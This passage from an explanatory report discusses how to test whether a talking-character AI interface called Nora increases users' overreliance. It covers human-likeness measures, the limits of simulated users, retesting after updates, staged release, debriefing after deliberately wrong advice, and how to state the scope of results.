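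A week later, the experimenters could measure regret with an established questionnaire such as the Decision Regret Scale. Ibrahim and colleagues list this scale alongside measures of behaviour during the conversation, such as the number of questions and the time between them, and afterwards, such as disclosing personal information on request. Regret makes more sense as an outcome when people ask about their own lives, since few will regret a choice made for an invented patient.

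Measures of human likeness can help explain why Nora has an effect. If Nora raises overreliance but doesn't seem any more human than the text box, the cause may be something else, such as the slower pace of speech. A single question, such as "how human was it?", is a poor measure of human likeness. Ischen, Wang and Smit (2026), in *The Right Kind of Human-Like*, use answers from 373 people to separate the human likeness of text chatbots into appearance, capacity and personality. Capacity includes seeming able to think, choose, feel and communicate, and personality includes competence, warmth and morality. They recommend combining direct questions with indirect ones about such qualities, because the two kinds measure different judgements. For example, someone can say that Nora is obviously a machine and still rate it as caring.

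Automated scores of the text can't replace these questions. A pilot study with three chatbots, *Comparing Automatic Metrics with Human Perceptions*, found that an automated score for anthropomorphism did not match users' ratings well. AnthroBench's scores agreed with people's ratings, but only in a comparison of two deliberately extreme chatbots.

### Simulated users as substitutes

A test with simulated users costs far less than one with people and can be repeated overnight. Evidence on how well simulated users match real ones has grown quickly, but it is mixed.

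Some evidence on simulated users is encouraging. *SimulatorArena* (2025) compared them with people in 909 conversations about maths tutoring and writing documents. Simulated users with detailed profiles rated the assistants much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.7. *SimGym* (2026), which is more relevant to interfaces, sends simulated shoppers through different versions of an online shop. It reports that they reliably predict how a design change affects what real shoppers add to their baskets.

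A larger comparison found that simulated users are too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers of the same airline and retail service agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. As a simulated customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and wrote a short message 1% of the time, compared with 29%. Simulators also supplied details that a real customer would have left out, as did the simulated patients in the British medical study.

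The simulators also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1 overrated its human likeness by 55% of the scale, which would be a serious fault in a test of Nora. Better models weren't consistently better simulators, and telling one simulator how it differed from people made it less realistic overall.

The choice of simulator can also change the result. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user. Simulators were the poorest match for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a company that relied on them would know least about how its product treats those users.

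Only one of these studies tested reliance itself. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, used language models as users to try to reproduce an experiment in which 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. For college maths, the people relied on 90.1% of answers that began confidently and 14.6% of those that began with doubt. One small model never relied on any answer, and another relied on most answers even when they sounded doubtful.

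The most accurate simulator in the study was wrong by 22.5 points on average. When it predicted how reliance differed between subjects such as maths and law, its average error was 8.3 points. Assuming no difference at all gave a smaller error of 4.6 points, and repeating the experiment with people would give about 3.5. Wang and Hu tested only open models, most of them released in 2024, and current models may do better. Until somebody shows that they do, simulated users are not an acceptable measure of overreliance.

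Simulations of commercial experiments have a similar problem with the size of effects. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026), Hut and Masoero, two researchers at Amazon, simulated 67 past A/B tests of marketing material. The simulated effects were far too large. They went in the right direction 70% of the time, but this is weak evidence of skill. Always guessing that a change would help was right 57% of the time, and the real results were so noisy that rerunning the experiments would have agreed with them only 69% of the time.

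Hut and Masoero reduced the squared error about 77-fold in 16 of the tests. They compared the simulated customers with the same customers' real behaviour before each experiment, then corrected the simulation. Nora's maker could do the same with records from its plain-text product. But the correction mainly shrinks exaggerated effects, so it does little for a prediction that gets the direction of an effect wrong.

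Simulated users can also change with the interface, a problem that *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) calls user drift. A real participant stays the same person whichever interface the experimenter assigns, but a language model told to play "a 40-year-old man" fills in the other details from context. It may play a lonelier man when it talks to Nora than when it types into a text box. The experiment would then compare two kinds of user as well as two interfaces.

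Lin and colleagues check for drift by asking the simulated users about something the interface can't have changed, such as their race. They measure the gap between the two sets of answers as

drift = ½ × sum over possible answers of |share giving that answer with Nora − share giving it with plain text|

If 60% of the plain-text users say they went to university and 75% of Nora's users do, the drift is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15. Small samples produce some drift by chance, so the figure needs to be compared with the drift expected from chance alone. Specifying the relevant traits in advance, such as how lonely the man is, can reduce the bias substantially. Adding less relevant traits helps inconsistently and sometimes increases the bias.

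Most simulators have a more basic defect for testing display-only cues, because they don't receive the display as input. A text-based simulator isn't exposed to a nine-second delay or the sound of a voice. An experimenter can tell it that the reply took nine seconds, but then it is predicting how people react to waiting rather than reacting to the wait itself.

Simulated users are better suited to deciding what to test on people. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject and both easy and hard cases, and reporting whether the agents rank the same way. In a shopping study, *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), simulated shoppers matched people on purchases and completed tasks but missed their emotional and critical reactions. A face or a voice is most likely to affect those reactions, which is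 a reason to choose the human tasks carefully.

### Reference interfaces and fixed scaffolding

Evaluators could also save money by sharing interfaces. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose testing every model under the same few sets of scaffolding, such as the four system prompts in their test of transcripts. Participants would use all four in a balanced order, on tasks with unstated requirements, such as planning a trip for someone whose dietary restriction isn't mentioned. The researchers would measure whether the result met those requirements, whether the user or the system made more of the corrections, and whether users could explain afterwards what the system had done.

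The same idea could apply to the display. Evaluators might agree on two reference interfaces: a plain text box with a two-second wait, and a talking character with a fixed face, voice and delay. Each new model would need one study with people instead of one for every product, and laboratories could compare their results. Nora's maker would then use a single model to test only how far Nora differs from the reference character.

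Adding those two results assumes there is no interaction, as in result 1. If result 3 is closer to the truth, the reference test could lead Nora to choose the wrong model. Developers can also tune for a published standard, and the standard will become outdated as users' habits change. Occasional full factorial tests would show whether the reference results still apply to real products.

### Retesting after a change

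A company doesn't have to repeat every test after each update. If it changes only Nora's timer or face, a test with saved replies is enough. If it changes the memory or the instructions, it should first grade the new replies without users, then show people a sample of those replies if the tone or the errors have changed. If it changes the model weights, it should repeat the model-only tests and show users a fresh sample of mistakes.

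Small harmful changes can add up. Suppose a company makes ten changes to Nora in a year, and each raises overreliance by 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting any one of them would take about 6,300 people per group, so the company would probably approve all ten. Together they could raise overreliance by half a standard deviation, which a test with 63 people per group could detect. So the company should keep a working copy of last year's interface and compare the current one with it.

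Staged release can find effects that are too rare to detect in a laboratory. The company runs an A/B test of the new version on a small share of its users, and expands the release only if the results are acceptable. An app with 50 million users could fill two groups of 23,500 with about 0.1% of its users. The test would need to measure an outcome that matters to users, not just return visits. It would also need a stopping rule fixed in advance, because checking the figures every day and stopping at the first alarming one produces false alarms.

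Staged release also exposes users to the harms it is meant to detect. If the new version doubles the rate of a serious harm from 1 to 2 per 1,000, about 47 people in the new group will be harmed instead of about 24, and the extra 23 or so didn't volunteer for an experiment. This is a good reason to run the laboratory test first, even though it can detect only larger and more common effects.

### Wrong advice and debriefing

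A test of overreliance has to give people bad advice. Even if the test uses invented patients and checkable questions, a participant may remember a false answer and later act on it. Researchers should not plant an error about cracked teeth in a conversation with someone who has a cracked tooth.

The test wouldn't work if participants knew in advance which advice was wrong, but researchers can truthfully tell them in the consent form that some of the assistant's advice will be wrong and that they will learn afterwards which. This warning may lower overreliance in every group, so the percentages will probably understate overreliance in ordinary use. The warning should distort the comparison between groups less, unless it affects Nora's users differently.

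The debriefing should show each false answer beside the correct one, and it should reach everyone, including people who leave early. The experimenters can then ask the five questions again to check that the corrections worked. If a voice makes mistakes more memorable, Nora's users may need more help to unlearn them. Tan and colleagues explained the purpose of their experiment at the end and let participants withdraw their data, which is a sensible minimum for a study that conceals what it is testing.

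Some questions are unsuitable for any experiment of this kind. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using simulated users to study young people's conversations or emotional attachment, where protecting participants is hard. Simulation is more ethical in these cases, but it predicts emotional reactions poorly, so the results are less trustworthy for these questions, where the stakes are highest.

### Stating what the test covers

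A company that has run these tests still has to describe the results without overstating them. Vishwarupe and colleagues offer a six-row template for an alignment profile, in which "not measured" is an acceptable answer. Here is how Nora's maker might fill it in after obtaining result 2.

| Row | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Level of the claim | Interaction |
| Evidence about the model | Model B; wrong on 10 of 100 health questions; training method not disclosed |
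| Evidence about interaction | Handling of unclear requests: partial. Help with checking answers: not measured |
| Scaffolding | Instructions fixed, memory off; display varied between plain text and Nora |
| Context of use | 1,130 American adults judging invented patients in one session |
| Scope of the claim | With model B and the September version of Nora, these users followed 70% of wrong answers, against 50% in plain text |

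The last row matters most because it stops the company from summarizing the result as "Nora is safe". The result doesn't cover teenagers, other languages, Nora with its memory on, or a user in the sixth month.

The template's interaction row covers the eight dimensions of the benchmark audit. Overreliance is not one of them, so the experiment's main finding appears only under scope. A seventh row for what users did, with the number of people and the margin of error, would fix this.

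The template also cannot force anyone to run the test. A company could write "not measured" in nearly every row and still advertise Nora as trustworthy. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this; they intend the profile to make such a contradiction visible to reviewers and leave it to them to object.
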